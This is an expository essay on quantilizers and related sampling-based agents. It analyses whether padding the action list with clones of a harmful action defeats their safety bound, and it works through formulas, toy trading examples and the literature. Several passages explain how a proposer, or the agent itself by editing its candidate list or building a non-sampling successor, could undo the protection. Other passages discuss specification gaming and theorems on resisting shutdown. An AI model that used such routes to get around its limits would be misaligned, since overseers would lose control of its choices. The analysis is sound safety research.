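# Splitting one harmful action into many variants: can it fool agents that choose by sampling?

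## How quantilizers and similar agents choose by sampling

Most formal models treat an AI agent as a maximizer, which scores each available action with a utility function and takes the one with the highest score. A mild optimizer is built to do well on its goal without pushing for the highest possible score. Some mild optimizers work by sampling. Their designers start from a probability distribution over actions that they regard as broadly acceptable, and the agent chooses at random from it, favouring the better-scoring actions. An action that was very unlikely under the original distribution should therefore stay fairly unlikely.

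The safety of an agent that chooses by sampling depends on dangerous actions having little probability to begin with. One objection is that someone, or the agent itself, might enter the same dangerous action many times in trivially different versions, and so make it more likely to be chosen. Whether this would work depends on exactly how these agents choose. The best-known of them is the quantilizer, which the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015.

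### Maximizing an incomplete score

Designers rarely manage to write down everything they care about. The score that an agent can compute is a proxy utility, u, and it may leave important things out. Call the harm that it fails to register the hidden cost, c, so that the true value of an action a is u(a) − c(a). For everyday actions the hidden cost may be small. But a maximizer searches for the largest u wherever it lies, and some actions score extremely well because they sacrifice whatever u omits. Taylor's own example, which MIRI's *New paper* announcement reprints, is an agent with the task of winning money on the stock market and no regard for whether it causes a crash. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor was then a research fellow.)

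Smaller versions of this problem are common in machine learning, and *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes several. An agent trained on the boat-racing game Coastrunners maximized its score by circling endlessly through a single boost instead of finishing the race. Simulated creatures selected for speed evolved large legs and fell over, which counted as moving fast. In a pinball game, an agent can trap the ball between two bumpers to keep scoring points.

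Taylor accepted that the score will have gaps and limited how far the agent can move away from behaviour that people already trust, rather than trying to improve the score until it leaves nothing out.

### The quantilizer, step by step

GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* page, an index of writing on the subject, dates Taylor's first post to 28 September 2015; a workshop paper followed in 2016. A quantilizer needs three things. One is the proxy utility u. Another is the base distribution, γ, which gives each action a a probability γ(a) before the agent takes any account of scores. In MIRI's description, γ might weight actions by how likely a human is to perform them. The last is a fraction q between 0 and 1, which sets how selective the agent is. The agent then proceeds as follows:

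1. Rank all the actions by u, best first.
2. Go down the ranking, adding up base probabilities, until the running total reaches q.
3. Give each action that fits wholly inside this top fraction the probability γ(a)/q, and each action below it probability zero.
4. Give the boundary action, the one at which the running total reaches or crosses q, whatever probability remains.
5. Draw one action at random from the resulting distribution, Q.

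The fourth step matters because actions come in lumps. Suppose a trading agent has four options, with scores in thousands of dollars:

| Action | Base probability γ | Proxy utility u | Quantilizer, q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulate the market | 1% | 100 | 10% |
| Make an unusually clever trade | 6% | 20 | 60% |
| Make an ordinary trade | 33% | 10 | 30% |
| Hold | 60% | 0 | 0% |

The top two actions use 7 of the 10 percentage points. Only 3 of the ordinary trade's 33 points fit in the remainder, so it is the boundary action. Dividing 1, 6 and 3 by 10 gives the last column.

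Two actions may also tie at the boundary. Carey, following Taylor, lets the designer order them arbitrarily. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), divide the leftover probability among the tied actions in proportion to their base probability. Trivially different versions of one action would routinely tie.

When the fraction q is 1, the quantilizer samples directly from γ, so it imitates people if γ is human-based. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer restricted to actions with nonzero probability under γ.

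### How much harm can get through

A quantilizer cannot multiply the probability of any action by more than 1/q. It multiplies the base probability of actions inside the top fraction by exactly 1/q and gives actions below it zero probability. The boundary action fills the part of q left over by the actions above it. Its base probability γ(a) is at least as large as this gap, because the base probabilities of the boundary action and everything above it add up to at least q. After the gap is divided by q, the boundary action's probability is therefore at most γ(a)/q.

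Now let H be the harmful group, meaning all versions of the dangerous action taken together, and let γ(H) be their total base probability. Adding up the inequality over the members of H gives

Q(H) ≤ γ(H)/q.

In the trading example, γ(H) is 1 percent and q is 10 percent, so the quantilizer manipulates the market at most 10 percent of the time. It reaches this limit because manipulation has the top score. A maximizer would manipulate the market every time. The protection weakens as q shrinks and the agent becomes more selective. At q = 2 percent the limit is 50 percent, and at q = 1 percent there is no protection left.

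The same step bounds the expected hidden cost. If c is never negative, then multiplying each Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q by c(a) and adding up gives

E_Q[c] ≤ E_γ[c]/q,

where E_Q and E_γ stand for averages under the quantilizer and under the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore costs at most ten times as much, in hidden harm, as sampling from γ would. Nobody needs to know which actions carry the harm. It is enough to know that γ carries little of it on average.

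Ten times a small probability may still be too much, depending on how harmful the action is. In the trading example, suppose manipulation has a hidden cost of 150 and the other actions have none. Sampling from the base distribution γ earns 5.5 on the proxy and loses 1.5 to hidden cost, for a true value of 4. The quantilizer earns 25 and loses 15, for a true value of 10, and the maximizer earns 100 and loses 150, for a true value of −50. The quantilizer does best here. But if the hidden cost is 1,000, the true values are −4.5 for the base distribution, −75 for the quantilizer and −900 for the maximizer, so the designer would have done better to stay with imitation. The quantilizer beats imitation only if the hidden cost is below about 217.

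*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even if nobody has inspected each apple. It also cautions that continuing to adjust q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the agent fails, possibly suddenly.

### Why no other rule gives a better guarantee

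Many other rules would also keep an agent close to γ. Taylor proved that the quantilizer is the best of them when the designers know u and γ, but know only that the hidden cost is never negative and that its average under γ is at most some number k. "Best" here means that it gives the strongest guarantee that holds for every such cost function.

Suppose a is the action whose probability a rule S inflates most relative to γ, making it t times as likely. An adversary can put all the hidden cost on a, up to the k/γ(a) that the limit k allows, so the expected hidden cost under S is t times k. A rule therefore guarantees an expected hidden cost of at most k/q only if it never makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under γ. A quantilizer earns the most proxy utility possible under that cap by raising the best-scoring action's probability to the cap, doing the same with the next,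 and stopping when the probability runs out. If S ever takes an action to which γ gives no probability, there is no guarantee, because the adversary can assign that action any hidden cost without affecting the average under γ.

Some natural-looking compromises fail this test. In a February 2019 post, *When to use quantilization*, Carey considers agents that maximize a weighted mix of the proxy score and closeness to human behaviour. These agents still tend to settle on one fixed action. If that action is rare under γ, as every action is when the options are nearly continuous, the hidden loss could be enormous.

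The theorem rests on an easily overlooked assumption that the proxy can miss harms but not benefits. If it can also miss benefits, the average hidden cost under γ may look small only because unseen benefits cancel unseen harms. A quantilizer might then keep the harms and drop the benefits. Carey's version of the guarantee allows for hidden benefits of up to some size b, but adds a loss of b(1 − q)/q, or nine times b at q = 10 percent. With no limit on hidden benefits or harms, only plain imitation has any guarantee. With a limit on the harms but none on the benefits, either imitation or outright maximizing has a better guarantee than quantilizing. Taylor's result also covers only a single choice, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

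Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of human play as the base distribution. In all three, the agents trained to maximize the proxy scored well on it but badly on the true measure, and the quantilizers beat them. The quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, where a simulated robot has to hop forward, and only at q = 1 percent. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the pinball game, the one task that met Taylor's assumption about sign. One likely reason is that the theorem covers an exact quantilizer with full access to γ, while Carey's agents had only a few hundred or a few thousand samples of play and a neural network that learned to approximate the best of them. Nearly any practical quantilizer will have this gap between the γ in the theorem and the γ it has learned.

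### Two relatives: best-of-n and the softmax policy

Some methods already used with language models closely resemble the quantilizer. The simplest is best-of-n, which draws n actions from the base distribution γ and takes the one with the highest proxy utility u. Here γ is usually a language model's distribution over responses, and u is a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people would prefer.

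In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) give the exact probabilities for best-of-n when no two actions have the same score. The winner scores no higher than a exactly when all n draws score no higher than a. Best-of-n therefore takes a with probability F(a)ⁿ − F⁻(a)ⁿ, where F(a) is the base probability of scoring at most u(a) and F⁻(a) is the base probability of scoring strictly less. In the trading example with n = 10, it manipulates the market with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent, close to the quantilizer's 10 percent. The two are close because best-of-n can take a harmful action only if at least one of the n draws is harmful, which has probability at most nγ(H). Thus n plays roughly the same role as 1/q does for a quantilizer, and the expected hidden cost is at most n times that of γ.

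The two rules still differ below the cut-off. The 0.1-quantilizer never holds, but best-of-10 holds about 0.6 percent of the time, when all ten draws are "hold". A larger n, like a smaller q, brings the agent closer to a maximizer. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved that with an imperfect reward model, performance degrades once n passes a threshold. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, they found that accuracy first rose and then fell as n grew, while the reward model's scores stayed high.

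The other relative does without a cut-off. The softmax policy weighted by a base distribution picks actions with probability

π(a) ∝ γ(a)exp(βu(a)),

where the sign ∝ means that one divides by the sum over all actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets how strongly the policy favours high scores. As *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes, β = 0 gives back the base distribution, and as β grows without limit the policy becomes plain maximization over the actions that γ allows. The formula is old. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution of statistical physics and remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

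The softmax policy matters for those models because of how developers train them. A common method rewards the model for a high score and penalizes it for drifting from its starting point. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new probabilities and the old ones. The policy that maximizes E[u] − KL/β is the softmax policy. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a simplified description of what such training produces, though real training only approximates it.

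A quantilizer and best-of-n use only the ranking of the scores, while the softmax policy uses their size. In the trading example, the softmax policy chooses market manipulation with a probability of about 2.5 percent at β = 0.01, 53 percent at β = 0.05, and 99 percent at β = 0.1. Doubling manipulation's score from 100 to 200 would not change the other two rules' probabilities of choosing it, but at β = 0.05 it would raise the softmax policy's probability from 53 to over 99 percent. Unless the designers also limit how high a score can go, the softmax policy has no fixed cap like the quantilizer's 1/q on how much it can multiply an action's original probability.

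Dandapanthula and colleagues work through a similar case. A base model produces bad outputs with total probability ε, and a faulty judge scores them higher than the good ones by some margin. However small ε is, the bad outputs come to hold most of the probability as β grows. With ε at 1 percent and a margin of 1, they have half the probability at β ≈ 4.6. The judge looks fine on typical samples from the base model, since 99 in 100 are good.

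### The question of the thousand variations

All of this takes γ as given. In September 2023, a reader of the forum LessWrong asked what happens if it is not, in response to a short introduction to quantilizers for beginners. The introduction described the method as ranking a set of possible actions and picking at random from, say, the top 10 percent. It suggested creating the set by asking many people to solve the task and training an AI to generate the kinds of things they would do.

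The reader, who posts as RamblinDash, drew an analogy from parenting. RamblinDash's children earned points for trying new foods, and the family often argued over which trivial changes to an old food made it a new one. RamblinDash asked whether a superintelligence could similarly generate "thousands of non-substantive variations for an effective, dangerous action" without varying the other actions. If the agent picks at random from the top tenth of a list full of copies of one dangerous plan, the randomness offers little protection.

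The reply in the thread was that the agent samples actions from a learned approximation of what humans, experts or some other trusted source would do, rather than writing the list itself. It then picks from the top few percent of those samples. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, sketched how one could build such an agent today. The developer first trains a policy they believe is safe, such as a language model or an imitator of human behaviour, then draws samples from it and scores them with a reward model to estimate the score at the chosen percentile. The system then keeps drawing samples, discards those below that score, and outputs an action that exceeds it. Chan added that best-of-n is simpler and almost as good, and that one can also pick at random from the top few percent of n samples.

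RamblinDash assumes a count-based distribution, in which each entry on the list has its own weight, so adding variants of an action increases their total weight. RamblinDash also assumes that the agent, or something it controls, decides what goes on the list. The reply relies on a mass-based distribution, which fixes the total probability of a kind of action. If trusted traders manipulate the market 1 percent of the time, all the ways of doing it share that 1 percent, however many a clever agent could think of. The reply also relies on the learned policy being a good copy of the trusted behaviour. Another commenter had doubts about that for language models, because their training text includes a lot of fiction, which may skew what they learn about how people behave.

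Taylor's definition allows any distribution γ and mentions human-likelihood weights only as an example, so both sides' readings are consistent with it. The count-based reading has some precedent in the technical literature, since Turner and Tadepalli analyse quantilizers using a base distribution that is uniform over the available options, which counts each option once. *Embedded Agency* leaves open the question of where "trusted" distributions would come from. Taylor's theorems hold for both a count-based and a mass-based γ, so they cannot settle which one a working system would have.

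## Testing what extra variants do under each selection rule

A short calculation shows how much the effect of splitting depends on whether γ is count-based or mass-based. It compares the total probability that an agent gives to the harmful group H before and after adding clones of the harmful action to the list of actions, with nothing else changed. Clones are variants that match the original in everything that matters to the choice, including their score. If H's total rises, splitting works against that agent. The same test works with clones of a harmless action, still measuring H's total.

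The test has to use the clones' total probability because their individual probabilities can mislead. If ten clones each have a tenth of the original action's probability, each looks rare, but the agent is as likely as before to do the dangerous thing.

### Eleven copies on a list of a hundred

Suppose an agent has a list of 100 actions. Ninety-nine are harmless, and the harmful one has the highest proxy utility. The base distribution γ is the simplest count-based distribution, which gives each entry a probability of 1 percent. A quantilizer with q = 10 percent picks at random from the top ten entries, so it takes the harmful action 10 percent of the time.

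Now let the list contain n harmless actions and k copies of the harmful one. The harmful group's base probability is γ(H) = k/(n + k). The copies outrank everything else, so they fill the top fraction first, and the quantilizer multiplies their probability by 1/q until they take up all of it:

P = min(1, k/(q(n + k))).

With 99 harmless actions, two copies give the harmful group a probability of about 20 percent, five give 48 percent and ten give 92 percent. With eleven copies the list has 110 entries, its top tenth consists of exactly those eleven, and the agent is certain to do harm. In general, the harmful group fills the top fraction when k = q(n + k), which rearranges to

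k = qn/(1 − q).

The number of copies needed grows in proportion to the number of harmless actions. At q = 10 percent, it takes one copy for every nine harmless actions, so a list of a million harmless actions would need about 111,000 copies, which a program could easily generate. A more selective agent needs fewer copies. At q = 1 percent, it takes only one for every 99 harmless actions, so with the original list the agent is certain to choose the harmful action even before extra copies are added.

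Taylor's bound, Q(H) ≤ γ(H)/q, still holds at every step, but γ(H) has risen from 1 percent to 10 percent, and the limit has risen with it. An agent that sampled directly from γ would also choose a harmful action ten times as often as before. If designers estimated the average hidden cost before the copies were added, their guarantee would apply to a distribution that the agent no longer uses.

Extra copies can get a harmful action chosen even when many harmless actions score higher. Suppose 49 harmless actions score higher than the harmful one and 50 score lower. If the harmful action appears only once, it falls outside the top ten, so the agent never chooses it. Adding copies with the same score lengthens the list and enlarges the top tenth, but the better actions still fill only 49 places in it. Once there are more than 391 copies, some of them enter the top tenth, and with 1,000 copies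 the agent chooses the harmful action 55 percent of the time.

Adding harmless actions also changes the risk. If 900 harmless actions that all rank at the bottom are added to the original 100, the quantilizer takes the harmful action 1 percent of the time instead of 10. The risk falls because the top tenth of the new list is the whole of the old list. The agent now picks evenly from all 100 original actions, including the low-ranked ones, as it would have done on the old list with q = 100 percent. If its operators are disappointed with the results and rerun it until it picks one of the original top ten, the chance of harm returns to 10 percent.

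With a count-based distribution, the risk depends partly on how finely the list divides the harmless options. A trading agent whose list has separate entries for buying 100 shares, 101 shares and so on is less likely to manipulate the market than one whose list just has "buy shares", even if both agents can do the same things.

### Sharing a fixed total

The result is different under a mass-based distribution, where γ(H) stays at 1 percent and the copies share it. With eleven copies, each has a base probability of about 0.09 percent. All of them fit inside the top tenth, so the quantilizer multiplies each probability by ten. Their total probability is then 10 percent, the same as it would be with one copy or 11,000.

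Splitting a harmful action into clones with the same score also leaves the group's total probability unchanged under the other sampling rules, wherever the group ranks. The quantilizer, best-of-n and the softmax policy all multiply an action's base probability by a factor that depends only on the action's score and on how γ spreads probability across scores. If the clones keep the original action's score and divide its base probability among them, that spread stays the same, so the factor and the group's total do too.

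For quantilizers, this argument assumes Turner and Tadepalli's proportional rule for ties. If the designer orders ties arbitrarily instead, a harmful group that ties with harmless actions at the boundary could become more or less likely to be chosen, depending on where its clones fall in the order.

For these three rules, the result of the clone test depends only on how γ treats the copies. One repair would therefore cover all three, but a person or system must recognize that the copies belong together before they can share a total.

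### The same list under other rules

The table gives the harmful action's total probability on the 100-action list, before and after each change.

| Rule | One copy | 11 copies, each with its own weight | 11 copies sharing 1% | One copy, 900 harmless additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling from γ | 1% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Quantilizer, q = 10% | 10% | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| Best-of-10 | 9.6% | 65% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
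| Softmax policy | 10% | 55% | 10% | 1.1% |
| Maximizer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With eleven copies, best-of-10 avoids harm only if all ten draws miss the harmful group. The probability of this is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. The probability of harm never reaches 100 percent, but it is 99.9 percent if copies make up half the list.

The softmax policy uses the size of the scores, so the example needs some. Suppose the harmless actions all score the same, and the harmful one scores enough more that its weight, exp(βu), is 11 times as large as theirs. It starts with 11 parts out of 110, or 10 percent. Eleven copies have 121 parts out of 220, or 55 percent. Each copy adds its own term to the sum, so together k copies have a weight of

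k·exp(βu) = exp(β(u + ln(k)/β)).

Copying an action k times therefore has exactly the same effect as raising its score by ln(k)/β. In the earlier trading example, where scores are in thousands of dollars, eleven copies at β = 0.05 have the same effect as adding about $48,000 to the action's apparent profit.

This bonus shrinks as β grows, so copies matter less under a softmax policy that favours high scores more strongly. An action that scores 100 below the best one needs about 148 copies to match the best one's probability at β = 0.05, and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. For quantilizers the effect is reversed, since a smaller q lowers the number of copies needed. The table assumes that the 900 padding actions score the same as the other harmless actions. If they scored far lower, they would barely affect the softmax policy, but they would affect the quantilizer and best-of-10 just as much, because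 those rules depend only on rank.

Exact copies do not change what a pure maximizer chooses, because the highest score stays the same. Ties are a small exception. If a harmful and a harmless action tie for best and the agent picks at random among the winning entries, eleven copies of the harmful action raise its chance of being chosen from 50 to 92 percent. The result also holds only for exact copies. If the agent estimates each variant's score separately and makes some errors, more variants give it more chances to overrate one. A maximizer that passes the clone test can still be dangerous, as the last row of the table shows.

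### Why the softmax policy counts copies

People who study human choice have long known about this weakness. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed an axiom, now usually called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever else is on offer. If someone orders tea twice as often as coffee, adding juice to the menu may reduce orders of both, but they should still order tea twice as often as coffee.

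This axiom comes close to forcing a designer to use the softmax policy, as Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, explains. Pitis uses a slightly stronger version, in which the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their values. Write ψ(x) for the odds when the difference is x. The odds of a against c must equal the odds of a against b times the odds of b against c, so

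ψ(x)ψ(y) = ψ(x + y).

If better actions also get higher probabilities, the only solutions are ψ(x) = exp(βx) with β above zero, which give the softmax policy. The argument needs at least three actions, because with only two there are no other odds to be consistent with. Pitis credits this part to Luce and then adds further axioms, including one about the value of having an option available. Together, the axioms determine both the softmax policy and how an agent using it should value its future decisions.

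IIA conflicts with the clone test when an added action is a copy of an existing one. Suppose the odds of the harmful action against some harmless one are r to 1, and the agent treats a copy just like the original. IIA keeps the original's odds at r to 1 after a copy is added, and the copy has the same odds, so the odds of choosing either one are 2r to 1. With k identical versions, including the original, they are kr to 1. To pass the clone test, the group's odds would have to stay at r to 1, so the original's own odds would have to fall to r/k to 1, which IIA forbids. No rule can therefore satisfy both requirements if it treats copies equally and gives the other actions any chance. The other probabilities need recalibrating when the new action is a copy, so copies are an exception to the practical advantage Pitis sees in IIA, that engineers can add or remove actions without recalibrating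 the rest.

The economist Gérard Debreu raised this problem in 1960. In the usual illustration, a commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus, and the bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in color. Under IIA, the car and the red bus must stay equally likely. The blue bus is as good as the red one, so each option has a probability of one third, and the probability of taking a bus rises from one half to two thirds. Most people would expect the car to stay at one half and the two buses to split the other half.

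In Pitis's version for language models, a model chooses between 11 responses of equal value, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The softmax policy gives the paraphrases together about 91 percent of the probability and the one different response about 9 percent. Copies can also distort the scores themselves. Pitis cites a 2023 finding by Xu and colleagues that reward models trained on the assumption of IIA misrank responses when one category has many near-duplicates among the candidates.

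Pitis suggests checking independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) in practice by fixing two actions and seeing whether the odds between them change as other actions are added or removed. In a system meant to resist splitting, those odds should stay the same when the added action is unrelated to the two, as IIA requires, but change when it is a copy of one of them.

The problem gets worse when an agent plans several steps ahead. In Pitis's theorem, the value of reaching a decision point is

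V = (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ(a)),

where Q(a) is the value of taking action a and carrying on from there. This is more than the average value of what the agent will do, and Pitis interprets the difference as the value of being able to choose. But if the menu consists of k copies of a single action worth Q, the formula gives Q + ln(k)/β. The agent has nothing real to choose between, and the formula still pays for a choice. Leaving discounting aside, such an agent would give up as much as ln(k)/β in actual reward to reach a state that lists one action k times instead of once. Copies can therefore influence where it goes long before it gets to them.

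A softmax policy weighted by a base distribution γ can correct for clones, because the odds between two actions depend on their base probabilities as well as their values. If clones share a fixed total in γ, each new clone lowers the others' base probabilities, so their combined chance of being chosen stays the same. The plain softmax policy is the special case in which γ is uniform, so each added clone raises that combined chance. Pitis's suggested remedy is the nested logit model, which groups similar actions.

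A quantilizer with a uniform γ violates IIA and still fails the clone test, so dropping IIA is not enough on its own. Thompson sampling also violates IIA. An agent that uses it draws a plausible value for each action from its beliefs and takes the action with the highest draw. In Pitis's example of this violation, action a is worth 2 or 5 and action b is worth 0 or 4, with each value equally likely. When these are the only two actions available, the agent picks b if it draws 2 for a and 4 for b, which happens 25 percent of the time.

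Under the same selection rule, the effect of adding a clone of b depends on whether the agent knows that the two actions are the same. If it knows that they share one unknown value, it makes a single draw for both, and their total chance of being chosen stays at 25 percent. If it draws a separate value for each, the chance that at least one draw is 4 rises to three quarters, and their total chance of being chosen rises to 37.5 percent.

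### Counting outcomes instead of copies

Counting also appears in a theorem about which outcomes an agent is likely to favour, which Turner and Tadepalli prove in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. The theorem compares a set of outcomes, A, with a larger set, B, that contains m copies of A. Roughly, this means that swapping outcomes in pairs can turn A into m different parts of B. The values of any utility function can be reassigned to different outcomes in many ways. For a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution, the reassignments that make B more likely than A outnumber those that make A more likely than B by at least m to 1.

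The running example comes from Pac-Man. The game can end with a ghost killing the player, or with the player eating a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. A quantilizer with q = 1/3 picks the ending with the highest utility, which is death in two of the six cases and a fruit in the other four. By the same kind of count, if most outcomes an agent could bring about require it to stay switched on or gain resources, most utility functions favour doing so.

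RamblinDash's worry is about adding thousands of variants to the list while the agent's goal stays the same, whereas the theorem varies the goal over a fixed list. The theorem also concerns sets of distinct outcomes (or, more generally, distinct probability distributions over outcomes), so two actions with identical consequences count as one. Trivial variants matter only if the model includes their consequences as separate outcomes, such as the same market crash with one more share sold. Then the reassignments include many goals under which the agent cares a great deal about that one share.

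Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to a 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues about agents that maximize perfectly. The objection is in effect a clone test of this kind of argument. In one of their examples, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down for good. Most reward functions favour entering a room, because the rooms contain several states and shutdown is a single state.

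Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If we accept this conclusion, designers have an easy fix for agents that resist shutdown. Alternatively, one could reply that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the Dreamland states are and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but the reply gives up the counting that produced the original conclusion about shutdown.

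The theorem is mathematically correct, but Thorstad's objection shows that its conclusion can depend on whether the modeller describes a situation as one outcome or as many, much as a uniform quantilizer's behaviour depends on its list. Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. Using counts of utility functions to predict how real systems behave would require some reason to think that training could just as easily have produced any of the rearrangements.

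### Heitzig's reply and the softmin step

Some designers have tried to avoid the problem by giving agents a different type of goal. In *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (2024), the mathematician Jobst Heitzig presents agents that aim for an expected result within an acceptable range instead of the highest possible one. A shopping agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. There are usually many ways to reach such a target, and the designers want to use this freedom to pick a safe one.

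When the argument about larger sets came up in response to these designs, Heitzig accepted that it applies to quantilizers and to satisficers, which pick at random from all options above some threshold, but had seen no formal proof that it covers every scheme based on expected utility. The argument seemed to depend on the agent choosing uniformly at random from some set of policies, which the aspiration-based agents don't do.

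This reply is only partly right. Turner and Tadepalli do prove such a result, for any rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the options' expected utilities. It covers maximizers, which need no randomness, because the proof counts utility functions rather than policies. Heitzig's agents do fall outside the result, but for another reason. They also use safety criteria that expected utility does not capture. They might still have the tendency, because other arguments for the same conclusion might apply to them.

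Whether splitting can fool these agents depends on how they choose actions. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) formalize the design in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. At each step, the agent draws one candidate from the full list of actions and a few more from shorter lists of actions that would push the expected result in particular directions. It then picks one of the candidates at random, with probabilities that keep the expected result on target and make the candidate from the full list as likely as possible.

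The number of variants can matter when the agent draws its candidates, but not in the last step, where the number of candidates is fixed and their probabilities depend on their expected results. The designers leave the drawing procedure open but suggest a softmin policy, which draws each action with probability proportional to exp(−βL(a)), where the loss L(a) combines several safety criteria. Every action on the list contributes its own term, so k copies of an action together have k times the weight of one. This has the same effect as lowering the action's loss by ln(k)/β.

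The number of variants therefore still affects the softmin step, although the safety criteria make splitting harder. In the earlier list of 99 equally safe actions and one harmful one, suppose the harmful action's loss is higher by 1. At β = 5, the agent draws it less than once in 10,000 times, and it would take about 1,630 copies to raise the chance of drawing a harmful action to 10 percent. At β = 1, 30 copies are enough. A large β would give more protection, but Dima and colleagues do not want the agent simply to minimize the loss, since that would be another form of optimizing an imperfect measure. They also suggest that picking at random among adequate actions is itself a safety measure, because a random action "is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way", but this is true only while harmful actions are rare on the list.

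One of their safety criteria, disordering potential, also counts actions. It is meant to measure how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state, and the designers define it as the largest possible entropy (a measure of unpredictability) of the sequence of future states. But their formula for computing it adds a term for every available action. If a state offers k actions that all lead to the same next state, where the episode ends, the future is completely predictable and the entropy is zero, but the formula gives ln(k). Extra copies of an action would therefore make a safe state look disorderly, and an agent that tries to avoid disorder might steer away from it.

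Another criterion could remove the effect of clones, but only at one setting. It penalizes actions that are unlikely under a default policy, such as one learned from watching people. If this is the only criterion in the loss, and w is its weight multiplied by β, the agent draws each clone with probability proportional to its default probability raised to the power w. If k clones split a fixed default probability equally, their combined sampling weight is k^(1−w) times that of the single original. At w = 1 the clones change nothing, and the agent is in effect sampling from a mass-based distribution. Eleven clones more than triple the group's sampling weight at w = 0.5 and cut it to one eleventh at w = 2.

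## Finding out who can add variants

Splitting a harmful action makes an agent more likely to choose it only if the split raises γ(H), the harmful group's total base probability. A quantilizer takes γ as given, so something else has to change it. This could be the way the designer writes actions down, a separate system that proposes candidates, repeated text in a model's training data, or records of the agent's own behaviour. Each depends on different conditions, which a designer can check one at a time.

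### The designer's own encoding

A harmful action can have many variants even if no adversary adds them. Suppose a trading agent can hold, place one order, or manipulate the market with three orders in a row. Each order can have any of 100 sizes, and we assume for simplicity that every combination of three sizes works as manipulation. A list of all the distinct options then has one way to hold, 100 ordinary trades and a million ways to manipulate the market. If γ gives each entry the same weight, manipulation has 99.99 percent of the probability.

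Now suppose the software stores every action as a type followed by three order sizes, draws all four at random, and ignores any size it doesn't need. Holding then has a million entries too, all of them clones, and each type of action has a third of the probability. The agent can do the same things in both cases.

Other formats give more probability to plans that are short to describe. If γ picks 30 random bits and a plan needs only the first 10, the other 20 can take any value, so about a million strings encode that plan. Its probability is 1 in 1,024, while a plan that needs all 30 bits has a probability of about one in a billion.

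This route matters only if γ is count-based and the format gives harmful actions more entries than their real likelihood justifies. Formal work often meets the first condition. Turner and Tadepalli's analysis and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) both define quantilizers for any base distribution but then use a uniform one.

### A separate system that proposes candidates

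Lawrence Chan's method of drawing from γ until an action scores above the cut-off takes 1/q draws on average. That is ten draws when q is 10 percent and a million when q is one in a million. If scoring a million actions is impractical, a designer may use a search program to find good candidates instead. If the agent then picks at random from the program's list, that list, rather than γ, determines the agent's actual base distribution.

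A capable proposer may have a motive to split actions even if nobody gave it a harmful goal. Suppose the 99 harmless actions in the earlier list each score 10 and the one harmful action scores 100. With q = 10 percent, the chosen action scores 19 on average. Including eleven copies of the harmful action raises this average to 100. If developers train the proposer to raise the score of the chosen action, submitting many versions of the top-scoring action is a good strategy, and the system as a whole becomes a maximizer again. A proposer with some other goal could use the same strategy, much as a party in an election might nominate extra candidates.

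Limiting the length of the list does not help much, because the proposer can fill every place with versions of one action. Weighting each candidate by its probability under the trusted γ works better, because all the versions of market manipulation then share their original 1 percent. This protection fails if the system rescales the weights so that the submitted candidates add up to 100 percent, since the proposer can then leave out the harmless actions and give market manipulation all the probability. The cap of γ(H)/q still holds if the missing actions keep their share, for instance if the agent does nothing with the probability that the proposals leave unassigned.

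A quantilizer that only follows Taylor's procedure has no reason to split actions, because it scores them under a fixed γ and never compares one γ with another. It might still be able to split them if one of its available actions is to edit the candidate list or to build a successor that doesn't sample. Such an action would rank high if u rewards its results. People sometimes build software agents, so even a γ based on human behaviour may give some probability to building such a successor.

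The usual cap also applies to these actions. If editing the list has a base probability of one in 10,000 and q is 10 percent, the quantilizer has at most a one in 1,000 chance of doing it on each choice. Over 1,000 independent choices, the chance that it happens at least once can be as high as 63 percent, and a single edit may be enough to undo the protection.

### Repeated text in training data

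A language model's distribution over responses can be count-based during training, even though it looks mass-based when the agent chooses. The model learns its probabilities from documents, and each copy of a document contributes to training.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how repetition in training data affects what a model produces. They used models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on two large collections of web text. For each 100-character passage, they counted how often it appeared in the training data and how often the model reproduced it word for word. The models reproduced a passage that appeared ten times in the data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. A model that matched the frequencies in its data would have reproduced it only ten times as often. The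 steep rise held for different passage lengths, model sizes and sampling methods.

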